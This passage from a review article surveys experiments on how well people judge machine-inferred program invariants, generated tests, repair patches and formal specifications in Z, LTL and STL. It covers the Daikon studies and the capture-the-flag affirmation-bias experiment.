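Daikon proposed two postconditions for it, in which `<==>` means that both sides are true or both are false:

```
topOfStack == -1   <==>   result == null
topOfStack >= 0    <==>   result != null
```

Together, the two postconditions state that the function returns null when the stack is empty and at no other time. It does return null when the stack is empty, but it can also return null when the stack isn't empty, because a user of the class can put a null on the stack. After that, `topOfStack` is 0 and `top` returns the stored null, which violates both postconditions. The code appears to rule this out because its only `null` is in the line that handles empty stacks.

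To find this counterexample, a reader has to read the function that adds items as well as `top`, and notice that it accepts anything. The reader also has to think of null as a possible item after reading code that uses null to mean "no item".

#### Variables that other functions can change

In the second pattern, a class has functions that set its internal variables directly and do not check whether the new values make sense. Programmers sometimes write such functions for speed and leave it to the caller to keep everything consistent. Matrix stores its numbers in an array, `A`, and the numbers of rows and columns in `m` and `n`. The following invented functions illustrate the problem:

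```
setRowCount(k):
    m = k

getArray():
    return A
```

Suppose Daikon proposes the postcondition that `getArray` returns exactly `m` rows. This holds for every sensible matrix, but it fails if someone calls `setRowCount(5)` on a matrix with three rows and then calls `getArray`, which returns three rows while `m` is 5. A programmer can't see the problem by reading `getArray` alone, because it arises only when the calls come in that order.

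Participants usually noticed this. They correctly rejected more than 80% of the Matrix invariants that fitted the pattern and overlooked only a handful. That may partly explain why the two Matrix groups had the highest average scores on incorrect invariants, since a reader who spots an unchecked setter can reject many invariants for the same reason.

#### A helper function with an unexpected definition

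The third pattern involves the notation. One of the functions that create a Matrix stores its inputs and does nothing else:

```
Matrix(A, m, n):
    this.A = A
    this.m = m
    this.n = n
```

Daikon's postcondition for it was `pairwiseEqual(this.A, A)`. The helper `pairwiseEqual` compares two arrays element by element, so the postcondition appears to mean that the new matrix contains the numbers it was given. This looks trivially true because the first line of the function makes `this.A` and `A` the same array.

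However, `pairwiseEqual` returns false if either input is null, even if both are. The call `Matrix(null, 0, 0)` sets `this.A` to null, so `pairwiseEqual(null, null)` returns false and the postcondition is false. The function permits this call. MathWorks and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (1998) document the function as a quick way to construct a matrix without checking the arguments. Participants had the definition of `pairwiseEqual` on paper, but few people would look up a function whose purpose seems clear from its name.

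#### Were these acceptances mistakes?

Under the experiment's rules, these invariants are incorrect because each fails on some run that the code allows. But Staats and colleagues call such invariants reasonable and possibly intended. They describe the input `Matrix(null, 0, 0)` as nonsensical, and users of the class are supposed to avoid a mismatch between the array and the row count. An engineer writing a specification for Matrix might well include the row-count invariant and add a precondition that forbids inconsistent values.

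The null on the stack is harder to dismiss, because a program that stores a null is using the class as documented. In the comments at the top of the source code, Weiss, who wrote StackAr, describes `push(x)` simply as inserting x, and the only errors he lists are for reading or removing items from an empty stack.

Removing the preconditions and declaring the program correct was meant to keep questions of intent out of the experiment. Those questions still arose for the most-missed invariants, because whether an invariant is false often depends on which inputs count as legitimate. Some participants who accepted these invariants may have overlooked an unusual input, while others may have considered it and decided that it didn't count, and the scores don't distinguish between the two. This ambiguity can't explain most of the errors, because most of the invariants didn't have it and a fair share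 of participants still misjudged them.

### Objections to the experiment

Most of the participants were not professional developers. Staats and colleagues reply that developers also vary in skill and that inferred invariants should be useful to more than an experienced few. They also found no correlation between success and grades, education or professional experience, but this is their weakest point because so few people took part. The KAIST graduate students generally did better than the KNU undergraduates, but they also had a longer introduction and more time, so the comparison does not show whether training helps.

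Researchers disagree about how far results from students apply to professionals. *The Price of Using Students* (2018) argues that it is hard to influence industry with experiments on students whose skill and motivation may differ from professionals'. In recent volumes of three leading software engineering journals, only 139 of 1,752 experiment participants were professionals. By contrast, *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (2025) reports that 62 students fixed a larger share of the bugs in a Java program than 42 professionals did. The conditions were unequal, since the students had been trained to fix bugs and the professionals had to cope with three staged interruptions.

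A more relevant finding, from earlier research that Romano and colleagues review, is that students and professionals perform similarly when they apply a technique that is new to both. Judging Daikon's output would be new to most professionals. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason to think that students were not the problem. Its participants, two thirds of them professional developers, also judged correct statements better than incorrect ones, and experience did not predict accuracy.

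Participants were also new to the code and short of time. The researchers answer that developers often have to maintain code others wrote, usually under time pressure, and that people in the trial runs understood the classes in about half the time allowed. But participants also had to judge the invariants. At 24 to 42 seconds per invariant, they could read each one and perhaps try an example or two, but could hardly follow a variable through 20 functions. More time might have improved the scores considerably. On the other hand, the classes were short and the programs simple, and someone who reviews an inference tool's output at work would face many more invariants.

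The small groups are a more serious problem for the explanations than for the main result. Each participant judged between 84 and 127 invariants, and the researchers used statistical methods that make few assumptions about the data. That is enough to establish that errors were common and that incorrect invariants were harder to judge. But many judgements from each person do not make up for having few participants. Without the student who caught 29 of StackAr's 30 false invariants, the average for that student's group would have dropped from 55.5% to 35%.

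Finally, participants worked on paper, without tools. Staats and colleagues left out static checkers on purpose because testers cannot count on having one. They found no working checker among ten candidates themselves, which supports that reasoning for 2012. Working on paper was a much greater restriction. A tester at a computer could have written a three-line program that puts a null on a stack and calls `top`, which would have exposed two false invariants within a minute. The researchers give practical reasons for using paper, and they also wanted to keep judging invariants separate from creating tests. The study therefore measured what people can do by reading alone. Its results do not flatly contradict those of 2002, mainly because participants in 2002 could run a checker as often as they liked.

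### What the researchers recommended

Based on these patterns, the researchers propose that tools express invariants in terms that are easy to understand, which `pairwiseEqual` is not. They also propose that users look out for unusual cases in which a sensible invariant fails, such as special return values and unchecked setters. They admit that such guidelines would deal with only the worst invariants.

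They also wanted tools to explain each invariant. Daikon reports invariants without the evidence for them, although it has that evidence in its records. An explanation might help people see why a true invariant holds, so that they spend less time trying to refute it. It might also help them see where the evidence for a false one is weak. For example, a reader who learned that no test had put a null on the stack would know where to look for a counterexample to the postconditions of `top`. At the time nobody had tested whether such explanations improve people's judgement.

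The experiment also could not determine whether inferring test oracles saves more work than it creates, because it measured only how people classified invariants. Staats and colleagues thought that careful users would correct some wrong rejections themselves, because they would try to demonstrate the violation and fail. The researchers worried more about wrong acceptances. A wrongly accepted invariant may cause a false alarm months later, and a programmer might then "repair" correct code, or lose patience with the tool and stop using it. The researchers knew of no study that had measured these effects.

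Finally, they proposed leaving people fewer false invariants to find. Besides comparing candidates with recorded values, a tool could track which parts of the program the tests reached, refute candidates with static analysis, or use symbolic execution. Symbolic execution works out the inputs that send a program down a particular path, so it can look for a case that breaks an invariant.

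## After 2012: filtering candidates and judging generated contracts, tests and patches

In *Feedback-Driven Dynamic Invariant Discovery* (2014), Zhang, Yang and colleagues used symbolic execution to remove false invariants before anyone had to read them. Hellendoorn and colleagues later trained a neural network to recognize doubtful ones. Meanwhile, other researchers studied how people judge similar output, namely suggested contracts, generated tests and generated bug fixes. In the experiments on tests and bug fixes, participants had computers and more time than the students in the 2012 Korean experiments, but they still often accepted wrong output.

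### Tests designed to break an invariant

Zhang and colleagues' tool, iDiscovery, alternates between Daikon and symbolic execution:

1. Daikon infers candidates from the existing tests.
2. iDiscovery inserts each candidate into the program as a check.
3. Symbolic execution works out what conditions an input must meet to make a check fail. A constraint solver, which finds values that satisfy a set of conditions, turns these into new tests.
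4. Daikon runs again with the new tests included, and the cycle repeats until the candidates stop changing.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with software for an aircraft's wheel brakes. One function takes the pedal position as an integer. Positions 1 to 4 produce a matching brake command, and any other number produces the command 0. The original tests used positions 0 to 5, which covered every branch, but three of the six invariants Daikon proposed in the example were still false. Two of the false ones were that the position is at least 0 and that it is less than an internal variable that always equals 100.

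The solver generated the positions -1000 and 100, which refuted all three. Daikon then replaced one of them with a weaker claim, that the position is at most 100. In the next round the solver generated 101, which refuted the weaker claim too. The other three candidates were not refuted.

iDiscovery judges candidates only against the code. The function accepts a pedal position of -1000, so "at least 0" is false, but an engineer might well want it as a precondition. In a program with a bug, such as the faulty `largest`, the new tests could also eliminate the one invariant that would have exposed the bug.

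The search also takes a lot of computation. Each path through a program can split into as many as m + 1 paths when it goes through m checks. iDiscovery reduces the work by testing one check at a time, stopping at the first violation of each, and reusing earlier solutions. In trials on Java programs, the candidates improved and stopped changing after a few rounds. Some of the remaining candidates may still be false, because symbolic execution doesn't always find an input that would refute them.

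Such a filter helps a reader less if the false invariants it leaves are harder to catch. In an invented example, a list has 60 true and 40 false invariants, and a reader wrongly rejects a quarter of the true ones and catches half of the false ones, roughly as the students did in 2012. The reader accepts 45 true and 20 false invariants, so 31% of the accepted set is false. If a tool first removes 20 of the false ones and the reader still catches half of the rest, the share falls to 18%. But the tool removes those for which a solver can find counterexamples, and the rest may also be harder for people to catch. If the reader catches only a quarter of them, the share is still 25%.

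### Predicting which invariants are false

Hellendoorn and colleagues investigated whether a model could recognize a false invariant from the source code, without running the program. To get reliable labels for testing the model, they randomly chose five functions from each of seven C# projects. Daikon had inferred 217 preconditions and 282 postconditions for these functions. Four raters with at least five years of development experience labelled the invariants, with two raters for each function. The raters could read the documentation, the rest of the class, and any functions that called the function or were called by it.

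The raters marked a condition irrelevant if it had nothing to do with any variable the function used, invalid if they found convincing evidence against it, and valid otherwise.

| Label | Preconditions | Postconditions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 26.5% | 35.7% | 31.7% |
| Invalid | 50.2% | 36.8% | 42.6% |
| Irrelevant | 23.3% | 27.5% | 25.7% |

Half of the preconditions were invalid, often because they described the inputs that the tests happened to use. For example, one function takes a list of names, and Daikon inferred that every name is either "Name" or "ToString". The raters also considered about 17% of the valid conditions useless. Nearly all of these stated that a value the function doesn't affect was unchanged.

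The two raters disagreed on about 25 conditions, or 5%, many of them over relevance. After the researchers clarified the rule and the raters discussed the remaining cases, only four were unresolved, and the researchers dropped them. The raters were much more consistent than the students' scores in 2012 would suggest, and experience, context and discussion may all have contributed. But they could agree and still be wrong. A condition counted as valid unless someone found evidence against it, so two raters who missed the same counterexample would both have called the condition valid. Hellendoorn and colleagues acknowledge that the reported share of valid conditions is probably slightly too high.

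Training a model required far more examples than people could label, so the researchers ran a random tenth of each project's tests, inferred invariants from that run, and repeated this 100 times. They labelled an invariant invalid if other runs contradicted it. For example, a run that includes the input 0 contradicts the claim that an absolute value is at least 1. Eight projects yielded about 95,000 examples. An invariant that no test contradicted was labelled valid, so some invalid invariants were mislabelled. Among the kinds of invariant the model handled, nearly 30% of those the raters had judged invalid were labelled valid in this data.

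Given a function and a proposed invariant, the model estimates the probability that the invariant is valid. When given one valid and one invalid invariant from the hand-labelled set, it ranked the valid one higher 83% of the time; guessing would score 50%. A version given the invariant but not the function scored only 61%.

One function in the set starts by checking whether a field is null, but Daikon inferred that the field is never null when the function starts. The check implies the programmer expected null to occur. The full model ranked this precondition in the bottom half, while the version that wasn't given the function ranked it in the top 20%.

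At 83% accuracy, the model still ranks the invalid invariant first in about one pair out of six. The figure also excludes irrelevant invariants and the more complicated kinds, which the model did not cover. Hellendoorn and colleagues recommend that developers look at the highest-ranked invariants first, but did not test this with developers. That order would probably save time, though a high rank might also persuade a reader to accept an invariant without looking for a counterexample.

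### Which suggested contracts developers keep

Developers choosing among suggestions in their own projects consider more than whether each one is true. Schiller, Donohue and colleagues (2014), in *Case Studies and Tools for Contract Specifications*, examined 90 open-source projects that used Code Contracts, Microsoft's system for writing contracts in languages such as C#. Of the 43,823 clauses developers had written, 73% only checked that data was present, for instance that an input was not null.

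The researchers then built an add-in that displays Daikon's suggestions in the programming environment and inserts the ones a developer selects. A developer from Mishra Reader, a news reader, and one from Sando, a code search engine, tried it on parts of their own programs, which had 4,400 and 2,300 lines respectively. Judging from the percentages that Schiller and colleagues report, Daikon inferred roughly 6,000 clauses for each part. About 14% of those for Mishra Reader said that something always had the same value, partly because the researchers had used a single username and password when they recorded the program.

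Both developers added contracts that expressed more than their earlier ones, but they used them for the same purposes and in similar places. Even after seeing the suggestions, the Mishra Reader developer left private functions, which only code in the same class can call, without contracts, reasoning that other code had already checked their inputs and that contracts there weren't worth the clutter and extra running time. One of the developers had never written a class invariant and accepted none of the suggested ones.

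Two people are too few to establish how developers usually choose, but their choices show why an acceptance rate from real use is a poor measure of accuracy. A developer may reject a true invariant because it serves no purpose they care about. Rejecting it for that reason can leave the specification too weak to catch a later bug, just as mistaking it for false can.

### Judging generated tests

Some tools generate tests by choosing inputs based on the code and recording whatever the program returns as the expected result. For the faulty `largest`, such a tool could produce a test that expects 0 for [-4, -2]. The test passes, and the bug remains hidden unless someone notices that 0 is wrong.

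Honfi (2017), in *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests*, reports how well such errors were noticed by 54 master's students who had been learning about software testing, including test generators, in a university course. Each student worked with a class from one of two open-source C# projects, either a class for amounts of digital assets or one that counts combinations and permutations. The researchers had planted three faults in each project. One fault made the code compare two amounts by the length of their identifiers instead of by quantity. Another removed a check against choosing more items than there were.

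Microsoft's IntelliTest then generated tests from the faulty code, and the researchers selected three for each of five functions. The students had to mark each of the 15 tests as correct or wrong, using the comments in the code as the specification. They could run and debug the code in a normal programming environment.

Only two students classified all 15 tests correctly. The median student accepted 33% of the tests that contained a fault and rejected 25% of the correct ones. A test took about two minutes on average, though this varied widely. *Classifying generated white-box tests* (Honfi and Micskei, 2019) combined this experiment with a second one, for a total of 106 graduate students. The median misclassification rate was 20%, and a test again took two minutes on average.

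The 33% is coarse because each student saw few faulty tests. If each planted fault affected one test, missing a single faulty test would produce the entire 33%. Under the same assumption, a student who marked every test in the first experiment as correct would have misclassified only 20%, so the combined median is a poor measure of skill. The wrong rejections are especially interesting because they repeat the surprising 2012 result in a setting where students could run the code.

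Judging a test should be easier than judging an invariant, because a test concerns one concrete case. The reader works out what the function should return for that input and compares it with the recorded value. An invariant covers every case, so the reader also has to search for an input, or a sequence of calls, that would break it. Since tests don't require that search, students who misjudged them must have misread the code or the comments, or been unsure of the intended behaviour. Readers can make the same mistakes with invariants, and can also overlook counterexamples.

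Error rates for invariants could still be lower than those for tests. The students in 2012 had less than a minute for each invariant, worked on paper, and judged it against the code, whereas these students judged tests against a description of what the code should do. Invariants also have an advantage, because a reader can question "the result is 0 or greater" without having seen any particular list, but generated tests reveal the bug in `largest` only if at least one uses a list such as [-4, -2].

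### Judging generated patches

A patch is a change to a program, usually to fix a bug. Automated repair tools try many small changes and propose one that makes all the tests pass. Like Daikon's false invariants, a wrong patch from these tools is consistent with every available test but fails on some other input.

Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, asked 40 graduate and senior undergraduate students to fix real bugs in open-source Java projects. The participants had a median of six years of programming experience. Each attempted four of nine bugs, with about 30 minutes for each. For one bug they received no suggestion. For the others they received the original developers' patch, or a correct or wrong patch from a repair tool, without being told which. All the suggested patches passed the project's tests. The instructions included a warning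 that passing the tests did not necessarily mean the bug was fixed.

The table below combines the two kinds of correct suggestion. Its last row adds up to 89 because for one bug the tool's correct patch was identical to the developers', so the researchers counted the attempts on that bug under both headings.

| Suggestion | Correct patch submitted | Wrong patch that passed the tests | Patch that failed a test | No patch |
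|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct | 83 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

With a wrong suggestion, 27 of 40 participants (67.5%) submitted a patch that passed the tests but did not properly fix the bug, compared with six of those given no suggestion. That increase was statistically significant, but the fall in correct patches, from 15 to 8, narrowly missed significance. Participants spent an average of 23.5 minutes with a wrong suggestion and 24.9 minutes with none, which was not a significant difference.

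Many participants were suspicious of the wrong suggestions. On average, they rated the quality of these at 6.05 out of 10, compared with 8.75 for the tools' correct suggestions. One wrote that a wrong patch made the tests pass but seemed to treat the symptoms. After 30 of the 40 attempts with a wrong suggestion, participants couldn't explain the underlying bug, and in 23 of these 30 they submitted the suggestion anyway. As in 2012, the researchers found no evidence that experience helped.

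Submitting a patch thus didn't mean that a participant believed it was correct. The participants had a time limit and a failing test, and the suggested patch made the failure disappear. Someone reviewing invariants has less reason to accept a doubtful one, since leaving it out breaks nothing immediately, so the 67.5% doesn't estimate how often people would accept false invariants. But with invariants too, doubt alone doesn't prevent acceptance when the reviewer has a task to finish and no quick way to find out whether the suggestion is correct.

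Offering several patches did not help programmers in a small experiment reported in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (Cambronero, Shen and colleagues, 2019). Twelve doctoral students with development experience tried to fix two bugs in C programs. Half of them received five patches for each bug, all of which passed the tests but only one of which was correct. The other half were told only which line was faulty. The group with patches produced no more correct fixes and was no faster. They mostly chose wrong patches and spent only 21% of their time inspecting the patches. They also tended to neglect patches that made large changes, which hurt them on one bug where the correct patch disabled a whole branch of the code.

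Reviewers can disagree even when they can see the correct patch. In *On reliability of patch correctness assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2019) asked 35 professional developers whether generated patches were equivalent to the original developers' correct ones. Five developers judged each of 189 patches. All five gave the same verdict on 118 patches (62%), or on 155 (82%) if "I don't know" answers are ignored. A majority agreed on all but two, so a panel could settle most cases where individual reviewers disagree.

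## Reading specifications in formal logic: experiments from 1996 to 2023

Daikon's invariants look much like the code they describe. Designers of safety-critical systems often write specifications in formal logic instead, because each formula has one exact meaning and software can analyze it. Since 1996, researchers have tested how well people understand these formulas. Trained readers usually explained single formulas correctly, but when they were wrong, they often thought a formula guaranteed something it did not. Someone who makes that error will overlook a specification that is too weak. In an experiment published in 2023 that tested whether people notice such specifications, participants answered correctly only 45% of the time.

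### Everyday reasoning about Z

Z is a specification language based on set theory and logic. It describes an operation by relating the values of variables before the operation to their values afterwards, which are marked with a prime, as in `colour'`. *Reasoning about formal software specifications* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1996) reports the first of a series of experiments, in which readers of formal specifications made many of the same faulty inferences that psychologists had observed with ordinary language.

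The larger experiments that followed involved 120 people who knew Z, including 72 academic staff and 22 professionals from software companies. They had used Z for 4.6 years on average, and nearly all had studied formal logic. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1998), in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, describe the experiment on the word "if" in detail. One of its tasks gave this rule, in which the arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right":

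```
(shape = circle)  =>  (colour' ≠ blue)
```

Participants had to say what follows about the shape if the colour is not blue after the operation. The correct answer is that nothing follows, because the rule doesn't cover rectangles. The tempting answer is that the shape was a circle.

The 16 tasks covered four inferences, with and without negations. Participants chose from four answers and had no time limit.

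| Given "if P then Q", and also | Tempting conclusion | Does it follow? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | Yes | 98% |
| Not Q | Not P | Yes | 83% |
| Not P | Not Q | No | 85% |
| Q | P | No | 73% |

The paper's ranked list gives the last two percentages the other way round, but its labels are probably swapped, because the last inference is the hardest in both the paper's discussion and its statistical model. On the worst task, 45% of a group drew a conclusion that did not follow.

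A reader who is told "if P, then Q" and infers P from Q has read "if" as "if and only if". The students in 2012 who accepted that StackAr's `top` function returns null only for an empty stack may have made the same mistake.

Half of the participants saw rules about colours and shapes and scored 79%. The others saw rules about realistic systems, such as a nuclear reactor, and scored 90%. In the other experiments, however, the group given abstract content did better on many tasks. Accuracy correlated with years of using Z (0.41) and with self-rated expertise (0.45), whereas the 2012 experiments had found no link with experience.

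Wording also mattered. Vinter and colleagues built a statistical model from their results and applied it to two equivalent versions of a specification for a missile system that had reported a hit. In the first version, if the missile is not at the target, the report is a miss. In the second, if the report is a hit, the missile is at the target. With the first version, the model predicts a 4.4% chance that an expert would fail to conclude that the missile is at the target. With the second, the predicted chance is 0.5%. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the model explained only 18% of the variation in the data.

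Participants tended to make the same mistakes. In a pilot study, everyone mistranslated one simple piece of Z in the same way. Vinter and colleagues point out that project teams may overlook such errors in peer review. Reviewers who all share a misreading cannot correct it the way they could correct one member's slip.

### Evidence that students can read Z

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested 25 students in the last third of a course on Z at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. The students correctly answered 89% of the questions about mathematical symbols, 79% of those about "if", and 63% of those about incomplete operations. They got 83% right when a rule contained a single "if", but 66% when one "if" was nested inside another. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer concluded that about two months of training is enough to understand specifications,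 and that the earlier negative findings "do not necessarily hold".

The two teams got similar results but interpreted them differently. Vinter's two groups averaged about 85% on rules with a single "if", against 83% in Klagenfurt. Vinter's team considered that error rate worrying in a specification for a critical system, while the Klagenfurt team considered the result good for students.

The students scored lowest when asked about what a specification leaves out. Suppose a Z operation for adding a book to a library states only that the book is in the catalogue afterwards. A program would leave the list of borrowers unchanged because no instruction changes it, but Z allows the list to become anything unless the specification says that it stays the same. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think their students treated specifications like programs and assumed that anything unmentioned stayed the same.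 They advise specification authors to spell out what an operation does in every situation.

### How people misread temporal logic

Z relates one moment to the next, but many requirements concern longer stretches of time. A robot may have to avoid people at all times and return to its charger at some point. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such requirements as statements about a trace, which is a sequence of states. It adds four main operators to "and", "or", "not" and "if":

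| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| always x | x holds now and in every later state |
| eventually x | x holds now or in at least one later state |
| next x | x holds in the next state |
| x until y | y holds now or later, and x holds in every state before that |

"Until" in LTL differs from the English word in two ways. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, use the example "no cookie until the homework is done". The LTL formula requires that the homework eventually get done, while the English sentence leaves open whether it ever will. Many people would also expect a cookie afterwards from the English sentence, but the formula doesn't specify whether there is one.

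Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022) began studying such misreadings after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and an audience with some knowledge of the subject didn't notice. They had 90 students on an applied logic course at an American university write questions for one another, and picked the questions that exposed the most confusion. They then gave some of these to two later classes and to 29 researchers, most of whom worked at least partly on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems.

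| Group | People | Errors when explaining a formula in English | Errors when writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Students thinking aloud, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |

Reading was much easier than writing, which is mildly encouraging for plans in which a person only approves a specification. But the questions were short, and even the researchers misread about one formula in seven.

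Two kinds of misreading make a formula seem stronger than it is. Some people believed that "x until y" requires x to stop when y begins. Others read a formula as if it began with "always". For example, one formula means that if a red light is on in the first state, it will be on three steps later. Both students and researchers thought this applied to every state in which the light is on. A reviewer who makes either mistake may approve a specification that permits behaviour they think it forbids.

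The most common misreading of "until" leads people to think that a formula guarantees less than it does. Half of the students in the 2021 class, nine of the eleven in 2022 and two of the researchers thought that "x until y" could be true even if y never happened. Not all reading errors, therefore, make people more likely to accept a formula.

A later study found similar error rates among specialists. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested 24 people's understanding of a version of LTL for finite traces, using a survey run through a research symposium. Respondents explained 20% of formulas wrongly and wrote 34% wrongly, but made errors on only 8% of questions about whether a given trace satisfied a formula. Judging a single trace seems to be the easiest of the three tasks, which favours methods like the one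 in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), where people label example traces instead of reading formulas.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can tell if a formula is the right one, which is a different skill from explaining it correctly. Most of the 62 adults who took part were members of the public on a list of volunteers at MIT, and the researchers also invited specialists in formal methods by email. Thirteen participants counted as familiar with formal methods.

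Participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag, in which blue agents had to avoid red ones, reach a flag and bring it home. The red agents never moved. Below the map was a set of rules for the blue team in signal temporal logic (STL), which extends temporal logic with measured quantities and time limits. Participants had to choose one of three answers:

- The rules are valid, because blue wins with every plan that follows them.
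- They are invalid, because no plan can follow them.
- They are invalid, because blue can follow them and still lose.

An invented specification shows what the third answer requires. It has two rules:

1. From step 0 to step 30, blue always stays more than one square away from red.
2. At some point between step 0 and step 20, blue is at the flag.

Neither rule is wrong, but the specification is too weak because no rule requires blue to return home after reaching the flag. Blue could follow both rules and stay there, although a player who imagines following them will probably imagine winning.

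The experiment is especially important for approving specifications because it tests whether people notice such gaps. Participants in the 2012 experiment judged each statement separately against the code, whereas Siu's participants had to compare all the behaviours a specification permits with a purpose stated elsewhere. That purpose, "Blue wins", represented what somebody wants from a system. The second answer covered the extreme case of a specification that is too strong, one that rules out every behaviour.

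After an introduction and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60 and rated their confidence in each answer. The specifications appeared as plain formulas, as English text with every symbol translated and nested parts indented, or as decision trees, which some researchers regard as easy to interpret. The longest specification had 49 symbols.

### What the participants got wrong

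The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This was better than the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers, but worse than calling every specification valid. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so that strategy would have scored about 50%.

More often than not, participants were right about valid specifications and wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues express these gaps between right and wrong answers as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. It was 0.82 for the valid specifications and -1.12 for those that allowed a loss, with the negative sign meaning that wrong answers were more common. By convention, a value of 0.8 or more in either direction counts as large.

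The second number alone is weaker evidence against the participants than it appears. Someone guessing among three answers would also be wrong more often than right, and some of the errors may have come from people who thought no plan could follow the rules. The difference between the two numbers is stronger evidence, because guessing would produce the same pattern on both kinds of specification. Siu and colleagues conclude that participants had an affirmation bias. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues found the same asymmetry in 2026.

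Format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English text, which translated every symbol. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the main problem. Participants apparently struggled to work out everything that the rules allowed. Accuracy fell slightly, but not significantly, as the specifications grew more complex. However, the specifications were all short, and Siu told MIT News in 2023 that they were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

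People who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, with a correlation of 0.28. The familiar group was highly confident, and not significantly less so when wrong. Unfamiliar participants were slightly less confident in their wrong answers, but the difference was too small to be useful. Thirteen people are too few to show that specialists can't tell when they are wrong, but these specialists' confidence would have done little to help a manager decide which approvals needed a second look.

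### Why people might lean towards acceptance

Siu and colleagues suggest three psychological causes. The first is that people may avoid the effort of establishing that something is false, because they take longer to process negative information than positive information, as Peter Wason's work in the 1950s found. The second is status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. The third is satisficing, or stopping at the first answer that seems good enough. A participant who found one winning plan may have declared the specification valid without looking for a losing one.

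Satisficing, which here means stopping after finding a winning plan, fits the results best. It would produce correct answers on every valid specification and wrong ones on exactly those that allow both wins and losses. Status quo bias is a weaker explanation because participants had no existing arrangement to preserve. The experiment can't separate these causes, but they call for different remedies. Someone who dislikes saying "invalid" needs encouragement to object, while someone who stops at a winning plan needs a reason to look for a losing one.

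To check whether the same bias appeared in another study, Siu and colleagues reanalyzed the questions in which Greenman's participants judged whether a trace satisfied a formula. When the trace did satisfy the formula, participants were right significantly more often than wrong in all three rounds. When it did not, the difference was not significant in one round and was less clear in another.

This is only weak evidence of a general bias towards "yes", because misreading "until" could produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks that y need never happen will accept a trace in which it never does. That mistake accounted for 29 of the 64 errors that Greenman and colleagues classified in the 2021 class, and for 9 of 14 in 2022.

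Siu and colleagues also say that the Z experiments found such biases, citing Vinter's thesis, *Evaluating formal specifications* (1998). Vinter and colleagues found systematic biases in their published experiment on "if", but this does not directly support the claim, because participants chose which conclusion followed from a rule and never had to accept or reject a specification.

### Claims that formal specifications are interpretable

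Many researchers in robotics and machine learning recommend temporal logic on the grounds that people can understand it, unlike the millions of numbers inside a neural network. Siu and colleagues searched a database of scientific publications for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparent". Of the 38 papers they found, 25 claimed that formal specifications help people understand a system. Three of these cited social science to support their approach, but none of the three built the cited findings into its method. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

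One query in one database will have missed some work. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports more favourable results from a different task. People with no training in logic used an interface to ask questions about a simulated driver's behaviour, and the system turned these questions into temporal logic queries. They were very good at interpreting and composing the queries, although some ignored constraints on what the driver did in between. Someone writing a query is asking for examples of a behaviour, so they don't have to consider every behaviour that a set of rules permits. People may therefore find temporal logic readable when they use it to request examples, but still fail to work out what a set of rules permits.

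### How far the 45% applies elsewhere

Siu and colleagues do not present their result as an estimate of how well people would check real robots. The task was new to all the participants, since most were not specialists in formal methods and even specialists rarely check specifications by hand. Real users would know their system and have some idea of how often its specifications are wrong. Experience with the task and the system would probably raise scores.

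The stakes were low. Participants received $5, plus about 67 cents for each correct answer and a chance of a $25 bonus. An engineer who could cause an accident by approving a bad specification might look harder for ways it could fail, though one facing a deadline might not. The experiment was also easier than real work in some ways, because the opponents stood still, the specifications were short, and participants knew exactly what counted as success.

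Participants also had no tool to search for a losing plan. The researchers could define a win precisely, so software could have done the checking. Human judgement is needed when nobody can define the goal that precisely, and the reviewer must then also decide what counts as a loss.

### Making people work through examples

Better notation, more practice and more effort are three obvious remedies. The 2023 experiment had already tried different notations. In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried to make people engage more deeply with each specification. Their 55 participants, again mostly from the public, each judged ten specifications as either valid or invalid. The game was simpler this time: a blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to a red one.

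A control group judged the specifications without drawing paths. Two other groups had to draw three winning paths across the map that obeyed a specification before calling it valid, or one losing path that obeyed it before calling it invalid. One of these two groups learned immediately if a path broke the rules, and the other received no feedback.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
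| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Participants who drew paths spent about twice as long, but their scores were not significantly higher. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also lasted only one session, and such teaching methods may take a whole course to show benefits. All three groups scored above the 50% expected from guessing. Their scores are not directly comparable with the 45% in the 2023 experiment, because participants there chose among three answers.

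This time, whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy, so the affirmation bias did not clearly reappear. Hurley and colleagues had changed the game, the answers and, for two groups, the procedure, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. But it suggests that the strong bias found in 2023 depended partly on how the researchers posed the question.

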